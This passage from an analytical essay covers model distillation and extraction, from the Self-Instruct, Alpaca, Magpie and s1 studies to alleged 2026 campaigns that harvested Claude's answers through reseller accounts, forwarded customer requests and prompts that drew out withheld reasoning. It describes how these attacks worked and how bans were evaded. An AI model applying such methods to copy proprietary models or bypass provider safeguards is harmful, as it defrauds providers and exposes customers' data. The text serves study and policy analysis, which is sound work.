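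The table shows the accuracy of each teacher and of three students, as percentages. The student in the third column had the teacher's own training data and architecture. The random inputs in the last column were noise for the image classifiers and strings of random words for the text classifiers.

| Task | Teacher | Student with the teacher's training data | Student with generated inputs | Student with random inputs |
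|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.7 | 85.3 | 82.6 | 38.3 |
| Skin cancer images | 92.3 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 82.3 |
| BBC news topics | 95.5 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| Film reviews | 86.7 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 62.4 |

Students trained on generated inputs came within five points of those trained on the real data. But these datasets are public, and the generators may have learned from them. To test this, Ye and colleagues made a new dataset from videos of cats, dogs and birds. A student trained on generated inputs reached 86.1% on it. This only partly answers the objection, because the dog and bird videos came from YouTube and a task with three classes is fairly easy.

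Ye and colleagues kept only the images that the teacher put in the intended class, so each label effectively comes from the prompt, and the teacher's answers just filter the images. The training set therefore leaves out the clearest evidence of the teacher's mistakes. The researchers argue that this selection still passes the teacher's biases to the student, and their CIFAR-10 student agreed with its teacher on 83.7% of test images. An imitator who wanted a closer copy could keep the rejected images and train on the teacher's labels for them.

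### Questions for language models

Random words can work much better than the table suggests. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied classifiers and question-answering models built on BERT, a language model from Google. One of these teachers took a passage and a question and marked the part of the passage that answered the question. To query it, the researchers made a passage of random words from Wikipedia, then made a question by picking some of those words, putting a word such as "what" at the front and adding a question mark at the end. The teacher marked some stretch of the gibberish, and the student learned to mark the same stretch.

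On real questions, this student scored 79.1 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct answer, and the teacher scored 90.6. Training the student on real Wikipedia paragraphs, with questions still made of random words, raised its score to 86.1. The researchers estimated that such an attack would cost at most a few hundred dollars. Like the attack with borrowed pictures, it depended on a student that already had general training, in this case in language. Ye and colleagues copied an older type of text classifier, which may partly explain why random words worked less well for them.

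Gibberish is much less useful against a chat assistant, which is likely to reply that it does not understand. The imitator needs sensible requests, varied enough to cover what people ask for. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write such requests, starting from 175 tasks written by people. For each new batch, they showed GPT-3 eight example instructions, six from the human-written tasks and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote any input that a new task needed, such as a paragraph to summarise, and the answer. A filter discarded any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the collection.

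The result was about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. When an expert checked one example for each of 200 instructions, only 54% had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. Even so, training GPT-3 on the collection raised its score on a large set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with examples and ratings from people. Most of the gain probably came from learning to carry out instructions, where the original model often just continued the text. It did not come from a better model's knowledge, because GPT-3 had generated the training data itself.

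Stanford's *Alpaca* (2023), by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, adapted the procedure to copy another company's model. The team simplified it and used text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, to write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on the result for less than another $100. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test used fairly short, general requests, so it shows that Alpaca could answer everyday instructions in a similar way, but gives little evidence about harder ones.

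### Both halves from one model

Self-Instruct and Alpaca still needed people to write the first tasks. *Magpie* (2024), by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, removed that step by having chat models write the users' questions themselves. Chat models process a conversation as one long text, with special markers where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely continuation was a message from a user, so the models wrote one. The researchers then added the marker for the assistant's turn, and the models answered the questions they had just written.

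Repeating this gave them 4 million pairs of questions and answers. They filtered these by criteria including quality and variety, and kept 300,000. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on this selection, performed about as well on some tests as Meta's chat version, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million examples and then on feedback. The teacher and student were from the same model family, which may have made copying easier, as it probably did for Nie and colleagues.

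A classifier cannot do this. It can say whether a picture shows a cat, but it cannot draw one, so the attacker has to get pictures from somewhere else. In the notation of the last section, a classifier supplies only *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x*. A language model also assigns a probability to the question, so an imitator can sample the whole example from

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*).

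The attacker draws a question from the first factor and an answer from the second. With a classifier, more labels help only while the attacker has new inputs to label. A generative teacher removes that limit because it can also write the questions, though some will be near-duplicates or make no sense.

Magpie's method requires control over the markers. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but commercial chat services normally insert the markers themselves. Their customers can still ask for questions in ordinary language, as Wang and colleagues did, and so get both the question and the answer in each example from the same teacher.

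The questions also follow the teacher's distribution, *p*(*x*), which may overlap little with what the imitator wants to copy. If one sampled question in fifty concerns tax law, someone building a tax assistant has to generate about 50,000 questions to get 1,000 useful ones. Naming the subject in the request takes far fewer questions, but the imitator has to know which subjects to name.

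## What more data improves and what it cannot

An imitator who gets both questions and answers from the teacher can buy as much training data as the budget allows, but the copy will not keep improving at the same rate. The copy may have too few parameters to do everything the teacher does. Even if it has enough, training may not find the right values for them. Random questions may also never bring out some of the teacher's behaviour.

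### A student of fixed size

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the quality of its teacher. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and they trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured loss on human-written text, so a low loss means that the student is a good language model, not necessarily a close copy. They predict the student's loss *S* from the teacher's loss *T*, the student's number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

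*S* = *T* + *g* × (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵞ,

where *g* = 1 / [*T*ᵃ × (1 + (*T*/(*d* × *U*))¹ᐟᶠ)ᵇᶠ].

*U* is the loss the same student would reach by training on *D* tokens of human text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

More training text shrinks *B*/*D*ᵝ towards zero but leaves *A*/*N*ᵅ unchanged. If the two terms start out equal, unlimited text can at most halve the sum in the bracket. After that, only a larger student would help. Under the formula as written, a student can never beat its teacher, though some students in the experiments did.

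A stronger teacher has a lower *T*, which reduces the first term of the formula but increases *g*. The student benefits at first, but past a point that depends on how *T* compares with *U*, the increase in *g* outweighs the reduction in *T* and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that more accurate image classifiers often made worse teachers, and that stopping the teacher's training early helped. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each model can learn, which depends only partly on size. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose with the teacher's quality in every case they tested, so a better teacher is harder to copy faithfully even when it produces a better student.

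The experiments also compared distillation with ordinary training on human text. Distillation gave a better student when training text was limited and a teacher already existed. With enough text, ordinary training matched or beat distillation, and it always did better when the budget included the compute used to train the teacher. An imitator can leave that compute out of its budget, because another company has already trained the teacher. But these students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which a customer of a commercial service doesn't get, so the fitted constants don't apply to training on sampled answers.

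### Training that stops short

A student with the same architecture as its teacher has enough capacity to copy it perfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained such students and found that most of them still disagreed with their teachers. The exception was a small digit classifier, which gave the same answer as its teacher on more than 99% of test images when it was trained with enough extra images of handwritten characters.

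They then tried a larger network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, and added training images from a generator trained on the same photographs. This raised the student's agreement with its teacher on the test images, but agreement stayed below 80%. On the training images, agreement fell as the set grew, to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images. The extra images gave the student more information about the teacher but also made the training problem harder to solve.

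Longer training helped only a little. In a simpler version of the experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own parameters would have given perfect agreement. When the researchers started the student from a blend of random values and the teacher's final parameters, a 25% share of the teacher's parameters made little difference, but 37.5% led to almost complete agreement. An imitator who can only send queries cannot do this, because they don't have the teacher's parameters.

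Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher's answers. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as closely as its own students did. Two models that are both good at a task will agree on many inputs, so high agreement alone is weak evidence that one copied the other.

Closer agreement did not always mean higher accuracy. When the teacher was a single network identical to the student, students trained on little data were more accurate than the teacher, and agreeing with it more made them less accurate. When the teacher combined three networks and was more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison with identical networks and smaller datasets. In its experiments, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more accuracy from distillation, but agreement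 never reached 100%.

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, had more success by training for far longer than usual. They compressed a large image classifier into one that needed about a tenth of the computing power. At each step they randomly cropped the training images, blended them in pairs, and showed the same result to teacher and student. On small collections of photographs, the student eventually matched the teacher's accuracy and did not overfit even after a million passes through the data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs, one student reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with its teacher's 83.0%. Their best student reached 82.8% after 9,600 passes.

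This method depends on getting new answers from the teacher on every pass through the data. When the researchers computed the teacher's answers once and reused them, the ImageNet student began to overfit after about 600 passes. An imitator working from saved answers has the same problem, and buying new ones for every pass would be expensive. At an illustrative $1 per 1,000 queries, 9,600 passes over ImageNet would take 12.3 billion queries and cost $12.3 million. The accuracy figures also don't establish that the student and teacher agree closely. A student that is right on 82.3% of images and a teacher that is right on 83.0% could disagree on as many as 34.7%, if they never erred on the same image.

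Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to conflict with those of Beyer and colleagues, whose distilled students clearly beat students trained on the human labels. The amount of human data may explain the difference. Beyer and colleagues had a fixed set of labelled photographs, so ordinary training had nothing new to learn from, while the teacher could label an unlimited number of crops and blends of those photographs.

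### Behaviour that random questions miss

Suppose a teacher does something unusual on one prompt in a million, such as giving a particular wrong dose for an obscure drug. The chance that *n* random prompts all miss this behaviour is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

If the teacher shows a behaviour on only one in a million prompts, a random sample of a million prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of 3 million still has a 5% chance. A single example may not be enough for the student to learn the behaviour, and a 95% chance of collecting at least ten requires about 15.7 million prompts. If the teacher has a thousand such behaviours, each on a different one-in-a-million set of prompts, 3 million prompts will miss about 50 of them. A 95% chance of seeing every one at least once requires about 9.9 million.

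Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal what is missing. An excess loss of 10 on each of the rare prompts raises the student's average loss by only 0.00001. Such gaps matter mainly to an imitator who wants fidelity.

A student model can sometimes fill a gap from related examples, as the one in Hinton's distillation experiment did when it recognised 3s without having seen any in training. This is less likely when the behaviour is arbitrary, like a planted fingerprint, because nothing else the teacher does points to it. Asking the teacher about the behaviour directly takes less data, but the imitator has to think of the behaviour first.

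### Paying for the answers

At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, and three million would cost $150,000. Smaller teachers are cheaper. A million answers from GPT-5.4 mini would cost about $17,000 at the rate that Zhang and colleagues gave.

Reasoning makes answers longer, and customers pay for the reasoning tokens even when they are hidden. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests. At the same illustrative price, 800,000 traces of that length would contain about 7 billion tokens and cost $176,000.

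A well-funded company could afford any of these sums, but making the estimates ten times as precise would take a hundred times as much data, raising the cost of the $50,000 dataset to $5 million. Another tenfold improvement would cost $500 million. An imitator will therefore probably stop once the student is good at the chosen task, long before it closely matches the teacher's probabilities.

### Style without ability

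Early copies of ChatGPT seemed remarkably good for their price. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether they were in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and some 37,000 other examples of its answers, then trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

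Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, a LLaMA model without imitation training also used a list only 13% of the time, compared with 81% for a copy trained on the full 150 million tokens and 83% for ChatGPT itself on a second try. The copies also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does.

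On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations did not help, but starting from a larger model did. In one example, a copy answered a technical question with a confident introduction, a tidy list and a summary, and nearly all of it was wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher was also based on people's preferences on short, general requests, so it could also have resulted from raters missing errors.

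Copying one narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test. The table shows the percentage of the test's questions that each LLaMA model then answered correctly. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
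| 6,000 questions and answers in the test's style | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a language model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a little fine-tuning mainly helps it use what it already has. So they thought matching all of ChatGPT's abilities would take a far larger and more varied dataset or a better starting model. They tried only supervised fine-tuning on fairly simple collections of answers, and noted that more sophisticated methods might do better.

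### What reasoning traces added

Two years later, a very small dataset produced a large improvement in mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions and saved a Google Gemini model's reasoning traces and solutions for them. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer. From the rest they selected 1,000 varied examples, favouring long traces. Training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors.

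The table shows the percentage of problems solved by this student, others of the same size, and R1. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH500 is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Training examples with traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as released | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
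| Trained on random Gemini traces | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Trained on selected Gemini traces (s1) | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Trained on all the Gemini traces | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 itself | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Using all 59,000 traces instead of the best 1,000 made almost no difference. The AIME 2024 scores, 50.0 and 53.3, differ by one problem out of 30. Choosing the examples well mattered more, although the best 1,000 beat a random 1,000 by only four AIME problems.

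A grading model judged only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct, so the student must have learned something other than right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the traces merely activated an ability Qwen had already gained from the large amount of reasoning in its original training. They did not test this directly, but it fits the small amount of data needed.

The s1 paper also reported that the model did better when it had more tokens to reason with. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that this pattern comes mainly from cutting the reasoning short at the lower settings and also appears in models without distillation. This weakens any claim that the traces taught the student to benefit from longer reasoning, but it doesn't affect the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME.

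DeepSeek's much larger dataset produced a better student model, but R1 was also a stronger teacher than the Gemini model, so the extra examples may not be the only reason. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve as much.

R1 gained much of its skill from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. An early version, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. A student model can learn the resulting methods from R1's traces without repeating the search that produced them. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that its distilled students were better than the small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar result with fewer than 1,000 R1 solutions to old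 AIME problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these solutions beat three models that other groups had trained from the same starting model using only reinforcement learning.

Evidence from 2026 is less favourable to small sets of traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on the s1 examples did not improve a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which scored 35.6% before and 35.0% after. Reinforcement learning raised the same model to 48.5%. This would be expected if traces mostly activate abilities that a model already has, because such a small model has fewer of them. The paper also reports that DAPO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6% on a group of tests, compared with 91.4% for DeepSeek's student of R1. But DAPO was one of the three models that did worse than distillation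 in the 2025 comparison, so the ranking seems to depend on the tests and the student.

The newer results fit Gudibande and colleagues' explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues started with a much stronger model than the LLaMA of 2023 and focused on problems with definite answers, which are closer to the 6,000 factual questions than to the general conversations. The training text had also changed from ordinary ChatGPT answers, which give the student model a conclusion in a certain style, to traces, which show it the steps, including failed attempts and the checks that catch them. Zhang and colleagues also found that student models did much better on mathematics and science problems when trained on full traces than on answers alone.

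These results don't show that a thousand traces can teach a student model facts it never learned. DeepSeek's student is 3 points behind R1 on MATH500 but 9 points behind on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on specialist knowledge. The comparison is rough because R1's score on MATH500 is nearly perfect, which limits how large its lead can be.

### Copying the copy

An imitator could save money by using the finished student to teach another one, but repeating this many times is risky. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied chains in which each model learns from the previous model's output. They described an effect they called model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear first and later models lose most of the variety in the original data.

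For example, the yes-or-no teacher from earlier says "yes" 70% of the time, and the first student matches the proportion in 100 of the teacher's answers. The typical error is 4.6 percentage points, so the student might say "yes" 74% of the time. The second student learns from 100 of the first student's answers, so its own random error is added to 74% rather than 70%. After 25 rounds, the typical error is about 22 points. If the chain continues for long enough, some student will be trained on 100 identical answers, and that student and all later ones will give only that answer.

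Rare answers are lost sooner than common ones. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing one that the teacher gives once in a thousand tries. If the sample misses it, a student that matches the sample exactly will never produce it, so later students cannot learn it. Real students usually give a small probability to answers missing from the sample, which slows the loss. But they also add errors from limited capacity and imperfect training, and the next model learns these too.

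Copying a fixed teacher once avoids this problem. The 25 rounds used 2,500 answers in total. If the imitator had taken all 2,500 from the original teacher, the typical error would have been 0.9 points instead of 22, and more answers would have reduced it further.

Training on a model's own output can also work when something outside the model checks that output. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, a program compared the model's final answers with known solutions or ran its code against prepared tests. Each round therefore added information about which attempts were right, and a chain of models copying one another never receives that information.

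## Bulk collection from commercial language models

To avoid the errors that accumulate in such a chain, an imitator has to keep querying the original teacher. In 2026, American developers reported that Chinese competitors were doing this on a very large scale. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek were reaching its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

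Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. In February, it attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by these three and by Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), the electronics company Xiaomi, and SenseTime. The table shows Anthropic's counts, which are all minimums, and daily averages calculated from the periods it gave.

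| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
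| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | none given | – | – |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. The letter covered 22 April to 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Tom's Hardware gives the letter's count as 28.8 million exchanges. The letter's period overlaps with the table's, so the two counts can't be added together.

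The figures are also hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May or later, another 122 million would have had to follow in the eight weeks after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic puts the busiest day at nearly 3 million. Either the campaign stayed close to its peak for weeks after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba some earlier traffic that it had left out in June. Its September report doesn't explain the difference.

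An exchange is also not the same as a training example. A coding assistant may send dozens of requests for one task, and some of the exchanges in the table had other purposes, such as grading answers. DeepSeek trained R1's student models on 800,000 examples, so 151 million exchanges would be far more than a similar project needs. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, as in the earlier illustration, the collection would cost about $7.6 million. The actual cost is unknown, partly because, according to Anthropic, some of the accounts ran on stolen payment cards and other customers' credentials.

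### Access

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs get around this through resellers, known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts under false identities and pass their customers' requests through those accounts. In February, Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. These services charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an article about an advisory that three US agencies issued in September. The agencies also accuse the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

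Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a customer of such a network. Anthropic says that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests, or about 860 each, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person could not keep up that rate, but an automated coding tool could.

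### Questions and answers

Some of the campaigns used prompts written specifically to collect training data. Anthropic says that variations of one prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Any one of these prompts could have come from an ordinary customer. The main targets were coding, software tool use, and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

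An imitator that already has customers can send their questions to the model it is copying and train on the answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some requests for its Kimi models to Claude and showed users Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests, sent through 5,380 accounts, over one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected requests from people who used its models through outside coding tools.

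Xiaomi's alleged method differed in that its customers received answers from its own models. Xiaomi allegedly saved their conversations and coding sessions and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Most of the replaying began as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract suitable users. The timing is weak evidence of intent, since companies commonly launch products with free trials.

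Customers' questions can be more useful to an imitator than questions a model writes for itself, few of which may concern the subjects the imitator cares about. Requests to a coding assistant already come in the proportions in which customers make them, and they include real files and unfinished programs that would be hard to invent. They can also include secrets. Anthropic says the forwarded requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from several large Chinese companies. It is less clear whether the customers had agreed to the forwarding. Anthropic describes it as silent, but also says it does not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers.

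A company can also buy transcripts instead of querying the model itself. According to Anthropic, some resellers save and sell the conversations that pass through their accounts, and SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. The sales may help fund the resellers' low prices. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created it to collect conversations. Anthropic does not say how many conversations were collected this way. They would be hard for a provider to count, because a conversation that later becomes training data looks like any other when it takes place.

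### Cleaning, grading and writing tasks

Saved answers need work before they can be used for training, because some are incomplete, badly formatted or wrong. The labs allegedly had Claude do much of this work too. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and says most of them were used to clean material Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude tidy long conversations, reconstruct the software environments used in coding sessions, and write both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model.

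Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, having it score answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. One advantage of training on scores instead of answers is that the student model can learn from its own attempts, including any that are better than what the teacher would have written, rather than only learning to write as the teacher does.

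Zhipu's researchers reportedly used public data on software vulnerabilities to make hacking challenges, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude mainly to evaluate those solutions. DeepSeek used Claude to write uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that the Chinese government censors.

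Anthropic also reports that several of the labs found ways to make Claude reveal reasoning it normally withholds. Sokhansanj found no evidence that anyone had obtained full hidden traces. If Anthropic's report is accurate, that finding is out of date, but the new evidence comes only from Anthropic.

Chinese researchers have openly published smaller versions of this process. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which the team used to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using OpenAI's GPT-4 and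 GPT-4o to write examples in languages besides Chinese. They then improved and graded these examples and trained smaller Qwen models on them.

These papers are better evidence that some Chinese developers train on the output of American models than an accusation is, because anyone can read them. They are not evidence of false accounts or forwarded customer requests, and they involve thousands of examples, far fewer than 151 million exchanges.

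### Attribution

A provider can compare the network addresses, payment details, timing and content of the requests it receives. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step, and that request metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It said that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, and it compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's published product plans. It also said that other companies had seen the same actors on their services in some cases. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

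Attribution is weakest where the companies shared networks. Anthropic says that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account doesn't identify the company behind a request. The traffic inside each account has to be sorted, and an error would move exchanges from one company's total to another's or count an unrelated customer as part of a campaign. Such errors could make the figure of 151 million wrong even if Alibaba was involved. The companies' employees may also have used Claude for ordinary work through the same resellers.

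Outsiders also cannot repeat the sorting. For a network of fraudulent dating apps described in the same September report, Anthropic published domain names and a network address that other investigators could look up, but it published nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, since the details could help the labs avoid detection or expose innocent customers, but readers have to take the attributions on trust. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and its February post also used the campaigns to argue for restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported.

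OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users, going back to July, and had linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. This lends some support to Anthropic's accusation because the two companies see different traffic. The accusations are not fully independent, however, because Anthropic shares technical evidence about these campaigns with other developers.

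IBTimes UK also describes a weaker claim, which the news site The Information attributed to unnamed people with direct knowledge. They said Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. When the article appeared, neither the two labs nor OpenAI had confirmed this, and nobody had published records that others could use to check it.

### What the accused say

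The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately answer questions about the US agencies' advisory, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, but IBTimes UK notes that it had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The expert they quoted, Tian Feng, called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology. He is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

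In July, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation that Moonshot had used American models to build Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September, the ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and accused Washington of double standards. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that models use to learn from one another. Beijing has also accused American developers of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

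The point about double standards has some merit, given Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another. But it doesn't address the more specific charges, such as the claim that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot could rebut that charge by having an outside auditor examine its server records.

DeepSeek gave a more detailed answer to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025. During peer review of its R1 paper at the journal *Nature*, its researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that they had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained answers from those models. The denial is plausible because OpenAI already hid the raw traces of its reasoning models at the time. However, it covers only R1 and its underlying model, not anything DeepSeek may have done in July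 2026, and DeepSeek has not released the training data others would need to check it.

### The US advisory and its dates

The American government's most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and another developer, StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They list the models each company used as teachers and, in many cases, the students it trained.

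Some of these details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data from 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. Several of the earlier models on the list also came out too late to help train the original V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. The earliest Claude model listed, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. DeepSeek did release updated versions of V3 in the second half of 2025, but if the agencies meant those, the collection period in the advisory ends too early.

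The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, since Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. A few weeks would be too short to build such a model but long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. However, the claim lacks support in Anthropic's September report, where one would expect to find it. The report mentions only one distillation case that involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker protections. Its account of Moonshot's campaign refers mostly to Claude Opus.

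Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Anyone can download it and run it privately, so collecting its answers requires neither an OpenAI account nor a reseller.

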